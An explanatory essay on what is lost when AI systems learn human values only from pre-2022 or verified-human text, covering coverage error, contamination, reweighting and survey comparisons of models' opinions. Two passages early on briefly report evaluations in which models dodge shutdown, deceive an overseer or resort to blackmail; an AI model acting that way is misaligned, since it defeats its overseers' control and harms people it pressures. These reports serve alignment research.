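# Who and What Is Missing When AI Values Are Learned from Pre-AI or Verified-Human Text

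## What restricting training data to pre-AI or verified-human text means

A large language model is a program that learns to write from an enormous body of existing text, most of it from the web. It also learns from that text what people approve of, want or think right, and its developers then deliberately correct what it has learned. People wrote nearly all of the text until ChatGPT came out in late 2022. Language models now write much of it, so some people propose teaching AI human values only from text that predates generative AI, or only from text verified as written by a human. Both restrictions are meant to keep AI from learning values that AI itself has influenced, but they also leave some people and some moral questions out of the data.

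### How a language model takes in values

In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers hide the next word in a stretch of text from the web or a book and have the model guess it (*Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, 2025). After a great many guesses, the model can continue almost any passage plausibly. Nobody marks anything as right or wrong at this stage, but a model can hardly predict how sentences about divorce, debt or eating meat usually continue without absorbing some of the writers' feelings about them. *Alignment Plausibility* (2026), a paper on AI in healthcare, lists such implicit values, along with knowledge, among the things a model acquires in pretraining.

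*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) shows that the choice of pretraining text can still affect a model after developers start correcting it. The researchers trained mid-sized models from scratch, varying only the text about AI systems, and then gave each model scenarios with two options, one of them misaligned (such as dodging a shutdown or deceiving an overseer). The model trained on ordinary web text chose the misaligned option 45% of the time on the main set of questions. Removing documents about AI, which made up 9.3% of the pretraining data, lowered the figure to 31%. Instead adding a small amount of AI-written text in which AIs behave well lowered it to 9%. Later training narrowed these differences but did not erase them. The experiment concerns how an AI should act, so it provides little evidence about how a model forms its views on abortion or taxes.

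The correction happens in post-training. Developers first show the model sample requests with good answers, a step called supervised fine-tuning. Then, in reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate the model's own answers, a second program learns to predict the ratings, and the developers train the model to score well with that program. Burden, Chiodo and colleagues, in *Model Collapse and the Right to Uncontaminated Human-Generated Data*, call this a "layer of manners" on top of the base model. Paid workers do most of the rating, and ordinary users add to it by clicking thumbs up or down. Developers can also use constitutional AI, in which they write down their principles and have another language model judge which of two answers fits them better.

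In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) found that fine-tuning changed models' stances more than preference training did. They stopped models at intervals during post-training, asked them 550 value-laden questions on topics such as immigration and abortion, and had another model classify the answers as support, neutral or oppose. Fine-tuning took effect early. In one model, the probability of a neutral answer on immigration rose by 38 percentage points and was close to its peak after only 9% of the training steps. Preference training on a standard dataset then changed little, because the answers that raters preferred and the answers they rejected took nearly the same stances. The models' final stances depended on which fine-tuning dataset was used, and an AI had written the answers in both. Conversations between real users and GPT-3.5 made the models more neutral, while a synthetic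 set of instructions made them more inclined to support.

### Where a restriction could apply

In pretraining, the restriction would mean dropping every page published after a certain date, or every page without a verified human author. In fine-tuning, it would mean paying people to write the sample answers. That would reverse current practice. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, developers now commonly use models to write both the answers and the preference data.

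These restrictions are harder to apply to preference training, in which raters judge text that a language model has just produced. No such ratings predate AI, so a strict date rule would leave developers with older substitutes such as opinion surveys. Verification fits better because developers can check that the rater is a person, although the text being rated still comes from a machine.

Written principles raise a different difficulty, because people may write them but a model learns them largely through text that other models produce. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, generated documents about Claude's constitution and stories about AIs behaving admirably, and trained on them. In a test with a fictional scenario where an AI can resort to blackmail, the rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%. A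 rule that allowed only human writing at every stage of training would exclude this material. A defender of the restriction could fairly reply that the material teaches a model how to act on values its developers have already settled, and is not evidence of what people value. The restriction is most plausible when it covers only value data, meaning the text, ratings or survey answers from which a model is supposed to learn what people think is right.

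### The date cutoff and its archives

A pre-AI cutoff is a date, usually the end of 2021 or November 2022, after which developers exclude text because AI may have written or shaped it. Burden and colleagues make the clearest case for one, though they are concerned with training data in general rather than values in particular. They call AI text in training data "contamination" and worry that it makes rare things disappear. Suppose that 1% of people wear red hats and the rest wear blue, and that a model learns from a random sample of 20 people. There is an 82% chance that the sample contains no red hats. If it contains none, the model writes only about blue hats, its output joins the web, the share of red hats falls to 0.5%, and the chance that the next sample misses them rises to 90%. After enough rounds, red hats disappear entirely. If opinions disappear in the same way, contamination removes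 minority views first, and a cutoff protects the people who hold them, even though one might expect it to harm them.

Text collected from the web can contaminate training data with AI writing. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the share of crawlable pages with AI-generated or AI-edited text rose from near zero before 2022 to about a quarter by August 2026.

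Several people have already acted on this worry. John Graham-Cumming, a former executive of the internet company Cloudflare, presented a catalogue of pre-AI material in the blog post *Low-background Steel* (2025). The name refers to steel made before the first nuclear explosions, which makers of sensitive instruments prize because it was never exposed to fallout. *Scientists once hoarded pre-nuclear steel; now we’re hoarding pre-AI content* (Edwards, 2025) reports that the site points to text, images and video from before AI content became widespread. *Why Pre-AI Content Could Become Media’s Most Valuable Asset* (2025) applies the idea commercially to publishers, arguing that a media company's old archive may be worth more than anything else it owns.

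Robyn Speer's wordfreq, an older project, stopped for similar reasons. It is a database of how often words occurred in many languages through about 2021, and Speer calls further updates unlikely in the project's description, *wordfreq*. In *Why wordfreq will not be updated*, Speer wrote, "I don't think anyone has reliable information about post-2021 language usage by humans." One example was the word "delve", which ChatGPT uses so much that its overall frequency rose about tenfold. But contamination was only part of the reason for ending updates to this favourite example of a pre-AI archive. Reddit and X had also closed off their data or made it expensive, and Speer did not want to do work that might benefit generative AI.

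Some makers of training corpora have deliberately used web crawls from 2021 to preserve human writing. One used a snapshot from the end of that year and kept only English documents.

The steel analogy is weaker for values than for the other uses, because someone who wants to know what people think is right may need their current views, while a radiation detector needs the same metal today as in 1950. The cutoff also gives some companies more market power. Burden and colleagues point out that companies with large stores of pre-2022 email, messages and posts would hold data no newcomer could collect, and they suggest that a trusted body might hold such data and license it.

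### Verification of authorship

Burden and colleagues also mention that anyone can alter a date stamp and that tools for detecting AI text do not work very well, which makes a date hard to rely on alone. A crawl with a known capture date avoids the first problem, but much other text does not. The alternative is verified-human data, meaning text or answers that a collector accepts only after checking that a person produced them. The check might be an AI-text detector, an identity document, supervision while the person writes, or a proof of personhood, a credential showing that an account belongs to a unique human. Unlike a fixed archive, such data can keep growing and include people and subjects that were absent in 2021.

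Unlike a pre-AI cutoff date, an authorship check cannot exclude opinions that people got from AI. It can confirm who wrote the text, but someone who has spent three years asking a chatbot about politics would pass as easily as anyone else.

### The worry about influence

That weakness matters because the stronger argument for a restriction is about views and not text. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, put it in a formal model. One AI advises a group of people who are all trying to estimate some unknown quantity. Each person tells the AI what they believe, the AI pools the answers and reports the result, and each person takes the report as independent evidence, although their own belief is already in it. They have counted themselves twice. The AI then learns from the inflated beliefs, and the cycle repeats. With N − 1 people, a weight λ₁ that the AI gives to each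 person and a weight λ₂ that each person gives to the AI, everything depends on whether

(N − 1) λ₁ λ₂ > 1.

Above the threshold, the group settles with growing confidence on something false instead of arriving at the truth. For 100 people, this happens if both weights exceed 0.1, though according to the paper, people tend to trust a source less as the group behind it grows.

The theorem is about a quantity with a true value, which moral opinions may not have, so it applies to values only by analogy. Qiu and colleagues also looked for the effect in logs of real conversations with ChatGPT. The range of concepts in users' messages dropped after new GPT versions came out and stayed down, which fits the hypothesis. In some cases diversity rose over time, which fits it less well.

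In this model, a cutoff date sets λ₁ to zero for everything people write afterwards, which makes the product zero and removes the loop. This is the strongest argument for a cutoff date, since verification cannot remove the loop this way.

But a model that stops listening has a cost of its own, and Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, work it out for personal assistants. Their simulated users adapt to changing social conditions at a rate w, while an assistant pulls them with strength α towards its picture of their past values, a picture it updates at a rate λ. If conditions drift steadily, users trail behind them by

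(α + λ) / (λw)

times the distance that conditions move in one step. With the paper's default settings this comes to 40, against 20 for users whom no AI influences. Make the assistant update ten times more slowly and it comes to 220. If the assistant never updates, the gap widens for as long as conditions keep changing. The model assumes that people do better by keeping up with their times, and a reader who thinks the times are getting worse will not be moved by it. Nor is a training corpus the same thing as an assistant's memory of one user. Still, a freeze ends the feedback loop and leaves the model's influence on people in place, and the influence is now that of 2021.

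In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) draw on psychology and economics to argue that people form preferences through interaction with tools, media and institutions, rather than having them ready-made. Recommendation algorithms were shaping what people wanted well before ChatGPT. On this view, text from 2021 is usefully free of chatbot influence, but not of machine influence in general. They also cite survey research in which a society's values shift as younger generations replace older ones. A frozen archive would not include those later changes.

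### Ways to go missing

In statistics, coverage error is the error in an estimate that arises because part of the population had no chance of being in the data. People can lose that chance in several ways, and the pre-AI and verified-human restrictions differ in which ones they cause.

| Who or what is missing | Pre-AI cutoff | Verified-human rule | Older than both? |
|---|---|---|---|
| People too young to write, or not yet online, at the cutoff | Causes the gap | Can admit them, if they pass the check | Partly: they were missing already, but later crawls could add them |
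| People online whose pages a filter removed | Preserves the gap | Preserves it if the same filters run | Yes |
| People whose own writing a detector labels as AI | Avoids the gap if the date alone decides | Causes it if a detector does the checking | No |
| People who write with AI help | Excludes all their AI-assisted text | Excludes it if the rule forbids assistance | No |
| People who cannot or will not prove who they are | Avoids the gap | Causes it | Only where a site already asked for proof |
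| Issues that did not yet exist | Causes the gap | Can admit them | Only until the next crawl |

Filters also exclude text, separately from the cutoff date. Developers have long used rules or classifiers to decide which web pages are good enough to keep, and *Alignment Plausibility* notes that defining quality is itself a value judgement. Language filters can also exclude people's writing. The maker of the 2021 corpus kept a document only if software rated each of three sampled passages at least 95% likely to be English, and a writer who moves between English and Spanish in the same post could easily fail that test. The filter causes this loss, but the cutoff makes it harder to repair because anything written now falls after it.

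AI-assisted text is the hardest to classify. Visokay and colleagues, like many who measure AI text, put pages that someone only revised with a language model in the same category as pages that a model wrote outright. That is reasonable for measuring the spread of AI, but excluding the whole category from training data would also exclude an argument that a person thought of, wrote in Portuguese and had a model translate. Unlike people who wrote publicly before 2022, those who began writing only once this help existed have no older text in the archive.

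Older text also lacks opinions on issues that arose after it was written. This is a different sort of gap, because no particular group of people is missing. Even a perfectly representative sample of everyone alive in 2021 would contain no considered opinion on a question that first came up in 2024, and reweighting the sample to count under-represented people more heavily could not supply one.

### What different kinds of evidence can show

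The evidence on these gaps is of very different kinds, and each kind supports only limited conclusions. A theoretical model can show that a harm follows from certain assumptions, and how large it would be, but not whether the assumptions hold. Counts of speakers, internet users or web pages measure how many people a dataset misses. Surveys are needed to find out whether those people think differently, and even a large difference in survey answers may not change what an AI model learns.

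Controlled tests give the strongest evidence of cause. Researchers run one filter or detector over texts by different groups, or train two models that differ only in their data, though they often use small models and texts they chose themselves. Observation and case reports show that something happens to people outside the laboratory, but rarely how often. Data-collection projects in communities missing from the data show what it takes to fill a gap and who agrees to help, but finding out whether a model's values change as a result requires training one on the new data.

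## How much a missing group can distort an estimate of human values

Suppose researchers want to know what share of people approve of some practice, and they have writing from only part of the population. Let m be the share of people who are missing. The true average is then (1 − m) times the average among the people the data cover, plus m times the average among the missing. Subtract this from the covered people's average, which is all the researchers can see, and what remains is the coverage error:

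error = m × (covered average − missing average)

If 20% of people are missing from the data, and 60% of the people covered approve of something but only 40% of the missing do, the true approval rate is 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 40% = 56%. The data give 60%, which is 4 points too high. Missing a large group doesn't distort the estimate if its members have the same views as everyone else, and missing a small group distorts it only slightly, even if its views are very unusual.

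Each person counts once in the formula, but in a web archive, someone who posted 5,000 comments before 2022 weighs 5,000 times as much as someone who posted one, so the covered average already leans towards prolific writers. The archive alone is also not enough to calculate m. The US Census Bureau's *Coverage Rates Definitions* divides a survey's estimate of a group's size by an independent estimate of the same group, but an independent estimate rarely exists for people who write web pages.

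Leaving out a group often changes an estimate only slightly. Pew Research Center's *Coverage Error in Internet Surveys* (2015) compared 406 results from a panel of American adults with and without the roughly 18% who answered by mail because they could not or would not answer online. Only nine results changed by 5 points or more, all about internet or technology use, and more than two-thirds changed by one point or not at all. The people who answered by mail were much older and poorer than the rest, and more of them called themselves conservative (42% against 33%). But a 9-point gap in 18% of the population changes the overall figure by less than 2 points.

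That is partly reassuring for anyone who favours a pre-AI cutoff. But Pew weighted the online respondents to match all adults in age, education, race and other traits before making the comparison. Nobody can do that with a web archive, because most of its writers are anonymous.

### Why a huge archive can still mislead

It is natural to hope that billions of pages will make up for a few missing people. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, proved an identity that rules this out. For any dataset, however someone collected it, the error of its average is exactly

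ρ × √((1 − f) / f) × σ

Here f is the fraction of the population in the data, σ is the standard deviation of people's views, and ρ is the correlation between holding a view and being in the data. In the example above, the formula gives 0.16 × 0.5 × 0.5, which is the same 4 points. The number of records matters only as a fraction of the population, so a million records from a large country can give a less accurate estimate than a thousand from a small town.

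Even a tiny ρ can make a large survey much less accurate. For the 2016 US presidential election, Meng estimated a correlation of about −0.005 between supporting Donald Trump and reporting it in a large survey. With a correlation of that size, answers from 2.3 million people, 1% of eligible voters, would be about as accurate as answers from 400 people chosen at random.

Survey estimates of vaccination in India in the summer of 2021 can be checked against known figures. According to *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data*, an online survey with a typical sample of 25,000 overestimated the share of adults with a first dose by an average of 37 percentage points, even after weighting. A designed survey of about 2,700 people was off by 14 points.

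The classic failure is the 1936 *Literary Digest* poll, which Sarig, Galili and Eilat (2023) describe in *balance*, their guide to weighting software. The magazine asked 10 million Americans how they would vote, heard from about 2.4 million and predicted a clear win for Alf Landon. Franklin Roosevelt took 62% of the vote. Later research attributed the error more to who replied, since people who strongly disliked Roosevelt were more likely to respond, than to the usual explanation, which is that the magazine missed poorer voters by drawing names from its readers, phone lists and club memberships. Verified-human data run the same risk, because a collector can invite everyone and still hear mainly from people who don't mind proving who they are.

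### Reweighting and its price

The standard correction is reweighting, which in its simplest form gives each text a weight equal to its group's share of the population divided by the group's share of the sample. Suppose 20 of 1,000 texts come from a group that makes up 20% of the population. The group has 2% of the texts, so each of its texts gets a weight of 10, and each of the other 980 gets about 0.816.

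The weighted average then has no systematic error, provided that the 20 who wrote resemble the members of their group who did not. The price is noise, because so much now depends on so few texts. Sarig and colleagues give a formula by the statistician Leslie Kish for the size of the random sample that would be equally precise:

effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

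The effective sample size here is 1,000² / (20 × 10² + 980 × 0.816²), or about 377. After reweighting, the researchers' 1,000 texts give an estimate only about as precise as one from 377 equally weighted texts.

Whether reweighting is worthwhile depends on how different the group is. If it differs from everyone else by 20 points, the unweighted average is 3.6 points off and reweighting clearly helps. If the gap is below about 11 points, reweighting adds more error through noise than it removes by reducing bias (measured by mean squared error). In a corpus of billions of pages, the noise shrinks, but giving a text a weight of 10 in training still amounts to showing it to the model ten times, so the model learns the quirks of 20 people as though they came from 200.

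Reweighting works on AI training data in favourable conditions. *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR* (2025) reports experiments on models trained with human labels to detect offensive language and hate speech in tweets. Models performed worse on offensive language when the labellers were unrepresentative, and duplicating existing labels from under-represented people made the models' predicted probabilities more accurate. The benefit was harder to judge for hate speech, which was rare in the data.

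Those researchers could ask the labellers who they were. For text scraped from the web, *TED-On* (2019), a framework for errors in research on online behaviour, describes two poor substitutes. Researchers can guess each author's age or gender from the profile, which adds errors, or they can use the demographics of the whole platform, although users are not equally active on every topic.

### A group with no texts at all

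When a group has no texts, its weight is its population share divided by zero, which no software can compute. Sarig and colleagues point out that a survey of people in the United States cannot be weighted to represent Canadians, no matter how much analysts know about the respondents. In practice, analysts give extra weight to a similar group, such as the youngest people in the archive in place of those who were too young to be in it. This assumes that the two groups have similar values.

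Without such an assumption, we can only put bounds on the estimate. Dominitz and Manski (2024), in *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error*, derive these bounds for people who refuse to answer election polls, and the same reasoning applies to people missing from the data. If the data cover 80% of the population, and 60% of those covered approve on a yes-or-no question, then approval in the whole population lies between 48% (if none of the missing approve) and 68% (if all of them do). The range is always m wide, here 20 points, and more text from the covered group does not narrow it. The safest single guess is the midpoint, 58%, which can be off by at most 10 points. Dominitz and Manski call weighting "useless" for someone who knows nothing about the missing.

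In their example, a *New York Times*/Siena poll from the summer of 2024, about 1.4% of the voters whom pollsters tried to reach responded. The conventional estimate for Trump was 54.4%, give or take 2.5 points. Without any assumptions about the voters who didn't respond, the estimate becomes 50.1%, give or take 49.3 points.

Few newspapers or model developers would rely on bounds this wide, but modest assumptions narrow them a great deal. If the people who did not respond were at most 10 points more favourable to Biden than those who did, the estimate for Trump is 49.5%, give or take 5.1. Likewise, if the missing fifth in the values example differ from everyone else by at most 10 points in either direction, overall approval lies between 58% and 62%. Nothing in the archive justifies choosing 10 points over 30, however, so supporting either figure requires asking at least a few of the missing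 people.

### Coverage error against contamination

A cutoff gets something in return for its coverage error, namely text that no chatbot has touched. Meng's identity holds only if the recorded views are people's real views, and contamination breaks that condition. Suppose that AI has shaped a share a of the newer text, and that it moves the views in that text by d points on average. Including the newer text then adds an error of about a × d. Writing g for the gap between the covered and the missing, and ignoring the signs, a cutoff gives the better estimate when

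m × g < a × d

With the earlier figures, the left side is 4 points. If AI has shaped a quarter of the newer text, it would have to shift the views in that quarter by more than 16 points, all in the same direction, for the cutoff to give the more accurate estimate.

Visokay and colleagues estimated the overall share of AI text at about 24%, and it is rising by some 8 points a year. The share ranged from 11.6% on the websites with the most and best links from other sites to 27.5% on those with the fewest, so a developer who collected only from well-linked sites would face less than half the contamination. These figures include old pages that are still online, so the share among pages written since 2022 must be higher.

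The size of d is much less certain. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* that British writers seemed 4.5 points more extreme on a 100-point scale with AI help. But in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), heavy use of AI led to nearly 70% more essays that took no side. Neither result quite measures d, which is a net shift. If AI makes supporters and opponents equally more emphatic, the average stays the same even though every text represents its author's view less accurately.

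Assume that all 4.5 points are in the same direction, which favors the cutoff. With a at 24%, contamination would then shift the estimate by about 1.1 points. Leaving out a fifth of the population would shift it just as much if that fifth differed from everyone else by a little over 5 points. The cutoff would improve the estimate on questions where the gap is smaller and worsen it where the gap is larger. Surveys can measure this gap, g, for instance between younger and older people, but it varies by question, so no single date can be right for all of them.

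Someone who favours the cutoff can object that a × d describes only one round of training. Say that AI-shaped text repeats whatever error the last model had learned and adds a fresh shift of d. After many rounds the error settles at

a × d / (1 − a)

This is a third more than a × d when AI shapes a quarter of the text, twice a × d when it shapes half, and five times a × d when it shapes 80%. The case for a cutoff therefore gets stronger as AI writes more of the web, but m also grows every year the cutoff date stays fixed, which strengthens the case against it.

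Developers could also keep the archive for the people it covers and add newer text only from the people it misses. Contamination would then cause an error of m × a × d. Because m drops out of the comparison, leaving the group out is better only if its views differ from everyone else's by less than a × d, or about 1 point using the figures above. This assumes that the missing people use AI no more than others do, that developers can tell which text is theirs, and that nobody in the archive has changed their mind since. Even if these assumptions are somewhat wrong, this approach looks better than a strict cutoff for any group with distinctive views.

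### Issues that nobody had considered

The archive contains no opinions on an issue that arose after the cutoff, no matter whose writing it includes, so there is nothing to reweight. In Meng's identity, f, the share of the population sampled, is zero, and the identity puts no limit on the error. In Dominitz and Manski's bounds, m, the share missing, is 100%, so approval could be anywhere from 0% to 100%.

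A model can still extrapolate from what people wrote before 2022 about forgery, grief and privacy to what they think about cloning a dead parent's voice. But those older views support different conclusions about voice cloning, and we don't know how people would weigh them against each other. Asking people now is more direct and need not cost much. A truly random sample of 400 people gives an answer to within about 5 percentage points.

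The way developers collect ratings can create the same kind of gap. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on training models to reflect diverse values, notes that if the model never offers the answer a minority would have preferred, the ratings do not show that preference. This happens even when members of the minority are among the raters.

### What an average leaves out

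By the coverage formula, leaving out a group that makes up 2% of the population and differs from everyone else by 50 points shifts the overall average by only one point. But a model that used this average as a guide to the group would be wrong about it by about 50 points.

Pew's figures show milder distortions among Americans aged 65 and over. Leaving out the people who answered by mail lowered estimated interest in reading the Bible by 10 points and raised the estimated share who felt very safe walking after dark by 10 points. There was no such difference among those under 30.

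Sampling the population uniformly does not solve this problem. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) combined a model's predictions of people's ratings with 200 real ratings. When the researchers drew the real ratings uniformly, their error ranges for raters of mixed ethnicity contained the correct value only 75% of the time. Taking more of the 200 ratings from groups whose ratings they expected the model to predict poorly raised that figure to at least 95% for every ethnic group.

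Coverage matters even if human values are not a population average. The mean is a poor moral standard, because majorities have approved of slavery and a model trained on the mean of everyone's opinions would weakly approve of most things. But Meng's identity applies to the average of any function of people's answers, including the share who would find a practice intolerable, so it also applies when a developer wants to know how opinions are spread or who would object. If the aim is to serve each group by its own values, as it is in some of the approaches in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, the factor m disappears from the error, and a group missing from the data suffers the whole gap g, however small the group is.

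The objection is harder to answer when it comes from someone who thinks that moral truth does not depend on what anybody believes. For that person, text is useful for its arguments, and one clear statement of an argument is as useful as a million. A missing group would matter only if its members had arguments that nobody else had made. But contamination would matter less too, since a sound argument is still sound after a chatbot restates it, and this would remove much of the reason for a cutoff.

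## Who wrote the English web before 2022, and whose views its models express

An archive of pre-AI text would consist largely of web pages, and nobody has a list of the people who wrote them. Some researchers count pages by country, date and language to estimate roughly who wrote the text. Others give survey questions to finished models and check whose answers the models' answers resemble. Both kinds of study point towards rich, English-speaking countries. There is less evidence for the causal claim connecting these findings, that models sound American because Americans wrote the web.

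### Counts of pages

C4 is a collection of English web text taken from the April 2019 snapshot of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that most developers of language models use. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, looked up where 175,000 randomly chosen C4 pages were hosted. Of these, 51.3% were hosted in the United States. India, Pakistan, Nigeria and the Philippines have the next-largest English-speaking populations, but for every 10,000 pages hosted in the United States, India hosted 340, the Philippines 10, Pakistan 6 and Nigeria 3. Nigeria, where tens of millions of people speak English, hosted about 27 pages in the whole sample.

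However, a server's location does not reliably show where an author is. A newspaper in Lagos that rents space in a Virginia data centre counts as American in this sample, so Nigeria's true share is probably higher, but nobody knows by how much. Country endings in web addresses, such as .ng, are also misleading. *Mapping Languages and Demographics with Georeferenced Corpora* (2020) points out that Estonian sites use their country's ending often while American sites seldom do, so counting endings overstates Estonia's share and understates that of the United States.

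The text is also mostly from one decade. Dodge and colleagues took a million pages from C4 and checked when the Internet Archive first saved each one. It first saved 92% of them between 2011 and 2019. Even though C4 dates from 2019, it contains some text that no person wrote. Google Patents supplies more of its text than any other site, and more than a tenth of those patents came from offices that require a language other than English. Google translates such patents by machine when no English version exists.

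These figures describe one collection, and others have a different make-up. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) reports that no single site dominates C4, whereas one repository of scientific papers supplies over 12% of the documents in RedPajama, another popular collection.

Common Crawl is a skewed sample of the web. It grew from a list of addresses that volunteers compiled in 2008, and it favours wikis, news sites and blogs, as Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026) explain in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*. It also leans heavily towards English. In mC4, the multilingual version of C4, English has 2.7 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), while Javanese, which tens of millions of people speak, has 600,000. Within any language, a small, active minority of users writes most of the content. Ziems and colleagues note that this minority is disproportionately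 from Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic (WEIRD) societies.

None of these counts is a count of people. Web pages rarely include the author's age, income or religion, which is why Dodge and colleagues say the usual advice to document a dataset's authors is hard to follow. We know that C4 has very few pages hosted on Nigerian servers, but not what share of its authors are Nigerian, let alone what share are Nigerian women over 50.

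Data collectors know more about the people who rate models' answers, and these groups can be small or unusual. Ziems and colleagues describe OpenAssistant, a volunteer project that collected rating data from more than 13,000 people in 35 languages. Half of the data was in English, 89.1% of the volunteers identified as male, and their median age was 26. For another dataset, from Peking University, 28 people did all the rating.

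### Comparisons with surveys

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) examines the opinions models express rather than who wrote the text. The researchers gave nine models 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew surveys and compared the results with the answers of 60 groups of Americans. They treated the probabilities a model gave to the options as if they were percentages in a poll.

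Their score works as follows. Say that a question has four options, running from "a great deal" to "not at all", and that out of 100 people in a group, 50 choose the first, 30 the second, 20 the third and nobody the fourth. The model's probabilities for the same options are 20%, 30%, 50% and zero. To turn the model's answers into the group's, 30 answers out of every 100 must move two steps, from the third option to the first. That makes 60 steps per 100 answers, or 0.6 per answer, a quantity called the Wasserstein distance. With four options the distance can be at most 3, so the score is

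1 − 0.6 / 3 = 0.8

and the researchers average such scores over all questions. A perfect match scores 1. In this example, half the group chose "a great deal" and the model gave that option only 20%, yet the score is still 0.8, so differences that look small can matter.

Models that had only been pretrained best matched the opinions of lower-income, politically moderate, and Protestant or Catholic Americans. OpenAI's models tuned with human feedback were closer to liberal, well-educated and wealthy Americans. For instance, the untuned model davinci scored 0.801 with people earning under $30,000 and 0.777 with those earning over $100,000, while the tuned model text-davinci-003 scored 0.692 with the lower-income group and 0.708 with the higher-income one. The tuned model matched both groups less well, mainly because it put more than 99% of its probability on a single option for most questions,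 which no real group does. Its answers gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99%, for example. Tuning doesn't always change which groups a model matches best, since a tuned model from AI21 Labs kept much the same pattern as the company's untuned ones. All nine models matched some groups badly, including widowed people and people over 65.

The untuned models' closeness to poorer Americans may partly result from how the score is calculated, because random answers score highest with the most divided groups. A program that picked options at random would score 0.73 with the group in the example, but 0.95 with a group whose answers split 30, 25, 25 and 20. If the untuned models were close to guessing on many questions, they would match the most divided groups regardless of who wrote their training text.

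Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) extended the method to other countries in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*. They used 2,556 questions from Pew's international polls and the World Values Survey, which asks representative samples of adults in dozens of countries the same questions about topics such as religion, family and politics. They tested one model, from Anthropic, and its answers were closest to those of the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. Its answers could still be far from those of Americans. Asked whether a good democracy or a strong economy is more important, it assigned a probability of 1.35% to the economy. In the surveys, 41% of Americans chose the economy, as did 49% of people in Turkey and 83% in Russia.

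*Which Humans?* (Atari, Xue and colleagues, 2023) put questions from the World Values Survey to OpenAI's GPT a thousand times each and compared its answers with those of 94,278 people in 65 nations. GPT's answers were closest to those of people in the United States and Uruguay, and farthest from those of people in countries such as Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan. Among the 49 nations with a measure of cultural distance from the United States, the more distant a nation was, the less its people's answers resembled GPT's, with a correlation of −0.70.

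Atari and colleagues think the training data is the most likely reason, which they summarise as "WEIRD in, WEIRD out", but they did not test this. In one of their own checks, a nation's resemblance to GPT correlated at 0.85 with both its income per head and the UN's Human Development Index, but at only 0.69 with the share of its people who use the internet. If the main cause were who had been online to write the text, internet use should perhaps have been the best predictor. But internet use is a crude measure of who writes, and rich countries have so much in common that 49 data points cannot separate the possible causes.

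### Do current models still lean the same way?

The models in those three studies are now outdated. More recent tests find the same general lean in newer models, but they also raise more doubt about how precisely anyone can measure it.

In *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025) used Santurkar and colleagues' score to compare eight models' answers with those of people in 66 countries and regions on 144 World Values Survey questions. They asked each model to estimate the percentage for each answer instead of using the probabilities the model assigned to the answers. GPT-5 had the highest average score, 0.86. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, scored about 0.90 with the United States and Chile but 0.79 with Egypt and Myanmar. Its score with China was not especially high, and its pattern across countries resembled GPT-4's.

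Santurkar and colleagues acknowledged that multiple-choice questions are an odd way to learn how a model advises people. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) instead used personal dilemmas with open-ended answers. It placed 840 answers from GPT-5.4, Claude and Gemini, written for people in 10 countries, on a scale from collectivist to individualist and compared them with each country's survey results. The models' advice was more individualist than the surveys by 0.76 points on average and by 1.85 points for Nigeria. For Japan it was 0.43 points less individualist, because the models relied on a traditional stereotype of the country. Compared with the surveys, the advice was most individualist on marriage and gender roles and less individualist on authority at work. How "Western" the advice was therefore varied by country and topic, and simply making a model less individualist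 would make its advice worse for Japan.

*Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (Nguyen and Ahmad, 2026) casts doubt on the precision of these measurements. The researchers gave twelve models ten survey questions that social scientists use to place countries on a two-dimensional map of values. Ten of the models answered enough questions to be placed, and all ten landed in the self-expression half of the map, where Western countries cluster. But the answers often changed when the researchers repeated each question with different random seeds and 30 different instructions. In 42% of model-question combinations, this noise was larger than the differences between models. Changing the tone of the instructions from neutral to friendly or combative moved one model by 2.4 units, about the distance between some countries. When asked to rate from 1 to 10 how justifiable homosexuality is,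 Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its original answer under 25 of 29 alternative instructions, though many of the changes must have been small.

Refusals are also a problem, because one Llama model answered none of the questions on abortion and homosexuality, which are among those on which countries differ most.

The two sets of results can be reconciled. When Liu, Kaneko and Chu shuffled the order of the options, the models' scores across countries barely changed (the correlations were all above 0.96). An average over 144 questions is steadier than a position based on ten, and the ranking of countries can be stable even if individual answers aren't. So there is good evidence that models as a group lean towards rich Western countries, but a claim that one model is closer to Sweden than to Canada is much less reliable.

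### Does skewed text cause the skewed answers?

If the national origin of training text determined a model's values, models trained on Chinese text should lean towards Chinese values, and some studies report that they do. *The Cultural Gene of Large Language Models* (2025) found that the Chinese model ERNIE Bot expressed collectivist values and acceptance of hierarchy, in line with Chinese survey measures, and described models as statistical mirrors of the texts they learn from. Negru, Lemnaru and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements*, found that models reflect the values of the countries where developers built them.

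Three of Alibaba's Qwen models do not fit this pattern. They were trained on a great deal of Chinese text, but Nguyen and Ahmad, who also tested DeepSeek-R1, found all three on the self-expression side of the map. They could not place a model with extra training on Arabic because it refused to answer the question about national pride. They asked all their questions in English, which may have favoured English-language attitudes.

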